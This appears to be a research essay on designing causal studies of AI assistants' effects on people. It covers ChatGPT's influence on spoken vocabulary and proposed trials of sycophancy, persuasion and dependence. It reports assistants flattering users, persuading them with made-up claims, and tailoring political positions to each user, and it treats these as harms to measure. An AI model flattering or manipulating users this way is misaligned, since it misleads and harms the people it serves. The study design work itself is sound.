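Online platforms often have no natural clusters. *Causal Effects with Unobserved Unit Types in Interacting Human–AI Systems* (Overman, Shirani and Bayati, 2026) proposes a method for platforms where humans mix with AI-run accounts and nobody knows who interacts with whom. Researchers fit an equation across many groups that predicts a group's average outcome from the share of the group treated, the share of the whole platform treated and the platform's previous average. They then use the equation to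 project what would happen to the humans if everyone or no one were treated. The method worked on a simulated platform whose users were language models. On a real platform, the projection would depend on whether the same equation held at treatment shares far from those the researchers had tried.

### Regions, cohorts and simultaneous trends

Nobody is likely to randomise whole towns for ten years, so evidence about slow harms will have to come partly from comparing places and generations that adopted a technology at different times. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, and a study that Haidt and Rausch cite found that symptoms of mental illness rose on campuses soon after it arrived. Because whole campuses got access together, the result includes the effects of friends' use.

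Haidt and Rausch also cite studies of Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States in which mental health worsened after high-speed internet arrived. They found one study with the opposite result, in which American regions had fewer suicides and better mental health after broadband expanded between 2000 and 2008. The researchers attributed this mainly to better local economies. Broadband brings jobs as well as social media, so a regional comparison measures the combined effect of everything that comes with it.

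Suppose that in a region where 60% of pupils now use AI assistants, unaided writing scores fall by 5 points between the pupils who left school in 2022 and those who leave in 2026. In another region, where 20% use them, scores fall by 3 points. If nothing else differed between the regions, the extra 40 percentage points of use would account for the 2-point difference, so universal use would lower scores by 5 points. AI would then account for 1 point of the fall in the low-use region, and trends that both regions share, such as the lasting effects of pandemic school closures, would account for the other 2.

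But if the high-use region also lost some of its best teachers, and this lowered its scores by 1 point, the estimate for universal use would be only 2.5. With only two regions, we can't separate the two effects, and testing ten thousand more pupils in each wouldn't help. New York City's school ban has the same weakness, because for this purpose the city is a single cluster.

### How ChatGPT changed spoken English

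ChatGPT became available to much of the English-speaking world at once, so researchers had no unexposed region for comparison. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore compared words instead of people in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*.

The researchers first had GPT models edit thousands of texts from before ChatGPT and recorded which words the models added. "Delve" ranked first. They then transcribed podcasts and used a classifier to keep 824,634 episodes that seemed unscripted, to rule out speakers reading ChatGPT's prose aloud. The latest version of the study runs to April 2026.

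To estimate how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, the researchers built a synthetic control from 100 words that the models neither favour nor avoid and whose popularity had moved like that of "delve" over the previous six years. They used a weighted average of these words, which tracked "delve" before ChatGPT's release, to predict how often people would say it afterwards. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcast episodes than predicted (95% interval 22% to 63%). When the researchers treated each of the 100 words as if ChatGPT had favoured it, none departed from its own prediction as strongly as "delve" did.

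The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, but sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common. Repeating the analysis with 28 false release dates from before ChatGPT's release showed no comparable acceleration, so a gradual change in fashion is unlikely to explain the rise.

The method assumes that ChatGPT didn't affect the use of the donor words. Yakura and colleagues call this "the binding assumption" and say they can't guarantee it, since ChatGPT might shift all language. They excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to "delve", because someone who starts saying "delve" may stop saying "explore". If ChatGPT still raised the use of the donor words by 5%, the true rise in "delve" would be 51%, and if it lowered their use by 5%, the true rise would be 37%. In both cases ChatGPT changed some words more than others, and the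 design can detect only that difference. If ChatGPT raised everyone's use of every word by the same percentage, the design would measure no effect.

An accompanying experiment measured the effect of a person's own use. A chatbot played a picture-guessing game with 496 people and consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything about its vocabulary. The podcast figures combine this direct influence with every other influence. A podcaster might pick up "delve" from ChatGPT, from an article written with it, or from a guest. Nobody knows which speakers used ChatGPT, so the data can't be used to divide the 44% among these routes.

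Other people's use may also have reversed the effect. "Delve" became known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models stopped favouring it. In the last six months of the data, the word was 15% less common than predicted in science and technology podcasts, and 35% less common in a sample covering all subjects. A researcher who compared only 2022 with 2026 might conclude that ChatGPT had made people avoid the word from the start.

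Vocabulary suits this method because English has thousands of words that ChatGPT hardly favours, and they can stand in for an unexposed population. Loneliness offers no such comparison, because each person has only one level of loneliness, and other people's AI use may affect that level.

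## Study designs for sycophancy, persuasion and dependence

Parikh and colleagues call for studies that use changes in policy and in model versions, because a platform that alters its safety filters changes many people's exposure at once. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is still unknown whether the effects of sycophancy grow or level off over months and years. The plans below propose one study of this kind for each harm. Their numbers are planning assumptions unless a source is named.

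| | Sycophancy | Persuasion | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimand | Effect of three months with a less affirming default, among adults who ask for personal advice | Movement towards the assistant's position six months after a conversation | Effect of six months with memory on how adults manage without the assistant |
| Dose | Unwarranted affirmations a month | Conversations in which the assistant takes a position | Months with memory on |
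| Source of variation | Random default style | Random content, and release dates that differ by region | Random date of getting memory |
| Outcome | Repair of a quarrel, satisfaction with other people | Agreement from 0 to 100, and a donation | A set task and help-seeking on blocked days |
| Estimator | Difference between assigned groups | Half the gap between "for" and "against" groups | Difference between groups on blocked days |
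| Main threat | Users change the style back or stop answering | The assistant tells different users different things | People keep their notes inside the assistant |
| Result against harm | No difference, although the dose clearly fell | No lasting movement, although opinions moved at first | Equal results on blocked days, although memory raised use |

### Sycophancy: a less affirming default

The company that runs an assistant draws a random sample of adults who have asked it for personal advice. Half get a default style that affirms them less, and the other half keep the current default. Everyone can still change the style in the settings.

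The study lowers the dose of affirmation because a company could hardly justify increasing flattery for hundreds of thousands of customers to find out whether it harms them. It therefore estimates only the effect of reducing affirmation from its current level. If that level is already low, the study can reduce it only slightly.

Estimates of this harm depend heavily on what the sycophantic chatbot is compared with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, used a disapproving chatbot because readers often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. Ibrahim and colleagues built a neutral version, and in an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make users blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore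 come from disapproval making people contrite. Researchers can avoid having to decide what counts as neutral by comparing two styles that a company would release.

An earlier version of the same paper by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) provides three survey items that measure intentions to repair a conflict: whether the person should apologise, do something to make things better, and change something about themselves. The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other party, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after the disapproving replies, compared with 50% after the sycophantic ones. The letters are closer to behaviour, but researchers running a three-month study can ask participants what they actually did.

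Participants should describe an unresolved quarrel before the company assigns the style. Three months later, the survey asks whether they have contacted the person, apologised or settled the matter. Asking only about quarrels since the start would lose the benefit of randomisation, because the style can affect which quarrels occur. For example, if flattery made people pick more fights, most of them trivial and easily mended, the more sycophantic group would repair a larger share of its quarrels even though flattery had only done harm.

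Some participants will have no quarrel to report. In the live experiment, Cheng and colleagues screened out 881 of 1,713 recruits, mainly by asking whether they had experienced a conflict very similar to one of four examples. Everyone can rate their satisfaction with other people, so that measure is a better basis for choosing the sample size.

### How many people the sycophancy study needs

For a comparison of two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is

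n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 15.7 / δ²

Here δ is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The three-week sycophancy trial found a difference of 0.20 in satisfaction with social interactions. Its participants had twelve conversations on topics chosen to invite flattery, and they couldn't switch styles. On a live platform, people also ask about topics that invite less flattery, such as spreadsheets, and some will change the setting.

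| Share of the trial's dose that assignment changes | Expected effect | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.20 | 390 |
| Half | 0.10 | 1,570 |
| A fifth | 0.04 | 9,800 |

Testing a fifth of the dose requires 25 times as many people, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect. This figure relies on the table's assumption that a fifth of the dose has a fifth of the effect, which the warmth trial gives some reason to doubt.

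This calculation is easy to get wrong. Cheng and colleagues aimed for 800 participants in the live experiment to detect effects of 0.1 or more, but with 400 in each group, the formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.2.

The plan has two main outcomes, repair and satisfaction. A researcher who preregisters both and splits the 5% significance level between them needs about 11,900 people per group instead of 9,800. Declaring one secondary avoids the larger sample, but the researcher has to choose before seeing the data. Satisfaction was an exploratory outcome in the three-week trial, so this study should make it the primary one.

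Survey nonresponse has a far larger effect on the size of the trial. If 5% of invited users answer the first survey and 60% of those answer the last, getting 9,800 complete responses per group requires inviting about 330,000 people to each. No university could arrange that without the company. Adjusting for satisfaction at the start lowers the 9,800 to about 6,300 if it correlates at 0.6 with satisfaction at the end. Choosing people who often ask for personal advice helps more. If assignment changes two-fifths of the trial's dose for them, about 2,450 per group are enough even without the adjustment.

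### Checking that the flattery fell

The researchers need to know how much the new default style changed the replies users received. An automated classifier can score millions of replies, but it may count politeness as flattery. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) rewrote human replies to show signs of listening first, and a standard set of sycophancy indicators then flagged almost every one as validating or more positive. If the new style is also less warm, such a classifier will exaggerate the fall in sycophancy. Dividing the effect on users by that exaggerated fall would understate the harm of each affirmation.

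Human raters can check a sample of the conversations. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) provides statements for this purpose. It developed them in three studies with about 290 people each, in which participants read an excerpt and rated the chatbot in it. The raters should not know which style produced each excerpt, and the users must have agreed to let someone read it.

The company needs only the main estimate, the intention-to-treat effect, for its decision. Dividing that effect by the change in affirmations would give the effect per affirmation only if the exclusion restriction held. It probably doesn't, because people may also chat less with an assistant that agrees with them less.

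At the end of their study, Cheng and colleagues told participants that the researchers had assigned the chatbot's stance and that it wasn't a real judgment of them. Researchers running the platform study should debrief users in the same way after the last survey, since users who learned their group earlier might change the setting.

With 9,800 people per group, the 95% margin of error is about 0.028 standard deviations. A result centred on zero would therefore rule out effects larger than 0.028 from the change in default, or about 0.14 from the trial's full dose if assignment changed the dose by a fifth as much as the trial did. That would be good evidence that the 0.20 effect from the three-week trial doesn't carry over to ordinary use, but it would not rule out a full-dose effect of 0.10. The result would be uninformative if the conversation records showed that the flattery had hardly fallen.

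### Persuasion: movement towards the model

An assistant can change many people's opinions without changing the average. If it moves 500 people six points towards a policy and another 500 six points away from it, average support doesn't change. Studies should therefore measure movement towards the position the assistant took. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) coded its data this way. A model rated how far each of 403 participants agreed with a statement in each round, and the researchers aligned the ratings so that a higher number always meant a view closer to the AI's position.

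To measure persuasion, a study has to randomly assign the position the assistant takes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations in which users who differed only in their stated political identity asked about subjects ranging from abortion to pineapple on pizza. It concludes that the systems' political biases depend on the user. An assistant that agrees with everyone may push left-wing and right-wing users further in the direction they already lean. If a researcher infers the assistant's position from the transcript, some of the apparent persuasion may be the user's influence on the assistant.

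The plan therefore randomises each participant to an assistant that argues for a policy, one that argues against it, or one that discusses a non-political subject. The effect is

(average change in the "for" group − average change in the "against" group) / 2

If the "for" group moves by +7 points and the "against" group by −3, the assistant moves people 5 points towards its position on average, which is half the difference between the two groups. The control group's change cancels out of this calculation, but it shows whether the assistant is equally persuasive in both directions. If the control group moves by +2, the assistant moves people 5 points in each direction and something else moves everyone by +2.

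Having the AI argue opposite positions to two groups also requires fewer participants than comparing one group with a control group. In the debater study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 1.9 points of AI persuasion remained after five to ten months, with an interval from 0.4 to 3.3. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjustment for where people started. Detecting a 1.9-point effect against a control group would take about 1,740 people per group. The gap between "for" and "against" would be 3.8 points, which would take about 435 per group. If half of the participants don't return after six months, the study would need to start with 870 per group.

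*Talk2AI*, the dataset of weekly conversations with 770 Italian adults, criticises persuasion research for measuring attitudes at a single end-point. The proposed study would measure them on the day, after a month and after six months. It also needs a behavioural outcome. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, how much people said they had learned correlated across strategies at 0.85 with the effect on attitudes but at −0.16 with the effect on behaviour. Giving participants the option to donate from their study payment would be an easy way to measure behaviour. In the debater study, a conversation with AI raised gifts to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, but the researchers detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

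These assistants have instructions to persuade, and ordinary assistants usually don't. A fourth group should therefore ask about the same policy and get the assistant's usual answer. That answer will probably have a smaller effect, so this group needs to be larger than the others.

### Consent and false claims

Telling participants too much beforehand can change the effect being measured. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss economic policy with ChatGPT and warned some of them that its training data leaned towards the opposing party. The warning made the conversations less persuasive. A consent form that mentions political bias could also reduce persuasion, so every group should read the same form. The form can say that the assistant may argue for a view.

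Debriefing is harder to arrange, because explaining the assignment straight after the conversation may undo the effect that researchers want to measure six months later. If they wait, some people will spend half a year believing things that an assistant made up. Participants can't be relied on to notice. In the debater study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with people's sense that it had lied or made things up. Researchers could limit the assistant to arguments they have checked, correct any errors the same day, and reveal the assigned position after six months. This would make the assistant more accurate than the ones people use at home, and perhaps less persuasive.

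### The regional half of the persuasion study

A trial of scattered individuals misses what people pass on to their friends, so the other half of the plan uses a new default model that reaches some regions six months before others, preferably in random order. Before the release, researchers use scripted users with different politics to ask the old and new models about forty policies, and record how the model's position on each policy has changed. They survey the same people in all the regions before the release and again just before the later regions get the new model. The changes below are invented.

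| Policy | New model compared with old | Early regions | Late regions | Difference | Movement towards the new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control | More favourable | +3 | +1 | +2 | +2 |
| Road pricing | Less favourable | −1 | +1 | −2 | +2 |
| School uniforms | Unchanged | +1 | +1 | 0 | – |
| Average of the first two | | +1 | +1 | 0 | +2 |

On average, opinion changed equally in the early and late regions, but on each policy it moved 2 points towards the new model's position. Opinion on school uniforms serves as a placebo outcome because the model's answers on that topic stayed the same. Researchers should publish the list of the model's positions before the second survey, so that they can't decide afterwards which way it had leaned on an ambiguous policy.

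Studying forty policies doesn't make up for having few regions, because one bitter local election could move opinion on a dozen policies at once. The table also fails if the model adapts its position to each user's politics, because it then pushes people in the same region in opposite directions. Recording participants' politics at the start would let researchers use the position the model took with scripted users with similar politics.

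A shift in people's opinions towards a model's is not always harmful. The participants in the study of perceived bias disagreed with the consensus among economists, so many people would call it an improvement if ChatGPT changed the participants' minds. The survey should therefore include factual questions that the assistant is known to get wrong, and the researchers should report the results for those questions separately.

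With 435 people remaining in each of the two opposing groups, an estimate of zero after six months would rule out a lasting shift in opinion of more than about 1.3 points from one conversation. This would be evidence against harm only if opinions had shifted on the day of the conversation, showing that the conversations were persuasive at first. If the regions showed no shift either, repeated use and talk between friends would also look less worrying.

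### Dependence: why a birthday is not enough

A new age limit offers an obvious way to study dependence. On 28 October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that bars a dozen kinds of chatbot feature for minors from 1 January 2027. *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* (Popular AI, 2026) lists simulated emotional relationships and "flattery or sycophancy" among them. Unlike the state's earlier law on reminders, this one treats users under 18 differently from adults. Its definition isn't limited to products sold as companions, according to *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

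The cutoff will be fuzzy because the ban also covers users whose age the company hasn't checked. An adult who refuses the check will get the same version as a 17-year-old. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers must delete age data after verification, so researchers will have to get birth dates from surveys or school records.

The small number of people near their 18th birthday is a bigger obstacle. Suppose the barred features raise a measure of dependence by 0.20 standard deviations, and a fifth of young people gain them at 18. The average then jumps by only 0.04 standard deviations at that age. Detecting a difference that small between two randomised groups would take 9,800 people in each. Fitting a trend line on each side of the birthday and measuring the gap between them there takes about four times as many, or roughly 39,000 people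 on each side. New York State has about 240,000 people in each year of age, so about 60,000 on each side are within three months of the birthday, and the researchers would have to survey about two-thirds of them.

Researchers could widen the window to a year on each side of the birthday and survey one person in six, but a straight line may not fit the data over those two years because most people leave school during them. Even in a larger state, people just past the birthday would have had only a few weeks to develop dependence.

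Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a California law signed in September 2026 makes operators either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone. If a company chooses to protect everyone, there is no cutoff at 18 in California, so researchers could instead compare adults there with adults in states where the company kept the features.

### Dependence: a staged release of memory

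A company launching a new memory feature can give it to a random half of adult accounts six months before the rest. Memory is a plausible cause of dependence because an assistant that already knows someone's job, family and habits takes less effort to ask. Every participant contributes to the comparison, whatever their age.

After six months, before the other half get memory, volunteers from both groups install software that blocks AI assistants on four days. On each blocked day, they all do the same writing and planning task and keep a short diary. The table gives invented scores out of ten for the tasks people had planned for themselves.

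| Group | Ordinary day | Blocked day | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months with memory | 8.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| No memory yet | 7.0 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The fall is twice as large with memory, but only half a point of the extra 1.5 points indicates dependence. The other point comes from memory making the assistant more useful on ordinary days, and the translator who benefits from an assistant every time would show a fall like that too. The half point is the difference between the groups on blocked days, when neither has an assistant. It shows that people who have used an assistant with memory for six months now manage less well alone.

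Even that half point could have a cause other than lost skill. Someone whose assistant remembers a client's preferences may have stopped writing them down, and can't look them up on days when the assistant is blocked. The set task helps separate lost skill from missing information, because the researchers supply everything needed to do it.

In the diary, people list each problem for which they would normally have used the assistant, and whether they solved it alone, asked another person, put it off or bypassed the block. More postponed problems and more attempts to bypass the block in the memory group would suggest dependence. Asking other people is harder to interpret because it may mean that a person can't manage alone, or that they still have friends to turn to, so the researchers should say in advance how they will count it. These outcomes avoid the flaw in existing scales, which count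 how often people use the assistant.

The diary should also record distress and performance separately. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) sorted 119 articles and found 36 on emotional or relational dependence and 15 on relying on chatbots for thinking. Someone could have either problem without the other, and a single score would not distinguish them.

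### Blocked days in practice

Many dependent users who would refuse the two-week break that Zhao and colleagues asked for might accept four separate days.

Participants can rule out dates in advance so that a block doesn't fall on the day of an exam or a deadline. The researchers then draw four of the remaining dates and announce each one only that morning, so that participants can't do the difficult work the day before. Anyone can end a block at any time, and the researchers record this as an outcome, because dropping those people from the analysis would remove the clearest cases of dependence.

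The Stanford experiment also shows how easily a study can recruit too few people. Zhao and colleagues chose their sample to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but the measured effect on loneliness was 0.10. If 0.10 is the true effect, an identical experiment would find a significant result only about 60% of the time. The memory study needs about 1,570 people per group to detect an effect of 0.10 on the set task.

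An experiment in which people stop using AI assistants should survey them again after they resume. In the Stanford experiment, people who had stopped for two weeks felt no significant difference in competence from the control group at the end of that period. Two weeks after getting their assistants back, they felt more competent than the control group by 0.18 standard deviations. This might be a delayed benefit, or it might be chance, since the experiment measured several outcomes.

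With 1,570 people per group, equal scores on the set task would rule out a loss of more than about 0.07 standard deviations. If the groups also matched on postponed problems, distress and attempts to get round the block, and the memory group had used the assistant more, that would be good evidence against harm from six months of memory. It would not show whether the assistant itself causes harm, because both groups had an assistant throughout.

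### What the other designs can add

| Design | Sycophancy | Persuasion | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed dose-response | Useful only if the dose is affirmations, not minutes | Weak, because people may prefer assistants that share their views | Weak, because dependence itself raises use |
| Two weeks or more without AI | Removes good advice along with the flattery | Shows whether opinions drift back | Shows distress at first and recovery later |
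| Outage | Too short, and removes everything at once | Too short to reverse a change of opinion | Good for postponed tasks and help-seeking, including among people who would refuse a trial |
| Age limit | Possible under New York's ban on flattery for minors | Poor, because people also gain the vote at 18 | Too few people near the birthday, and too little time |
| Model update | Good if one version flatters less and the company logs versions | Good if the model's position changes on some policies but not others | Shows attachment to the old model, but not lost skill |
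| Randomising whole schools or towns | Can include the other party to a quarrel | Includes opinions passed on by friends | Shows whether people help each other when all of them lose the assistant |

An outage study costs little if researchers prepare for it. They can recruit a panel and agree on the questions now, then send the survey within hours of the next long outage and again at the same time the following week. Preregistration matters more than usual here, because a team that chooses which outages to include afterwards could leave out those that nobody seemed to mind.

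The New York law has a firmer deadline. To separate the ban's effects from those of everything else that changes at 18, researchers need to measure the jump in outcomes at that age by 31 December 2026, before the ban begins. A survey that month could ask for exact birth dates, satisfaction with friends and family, and how often the assistant takes the user's side. It would probably be too small to detect harm, but repeating it in 2027 could show whether the ban had changed how much flattery 17-year-olds get. If it had not, the larger study would not be worth funding.
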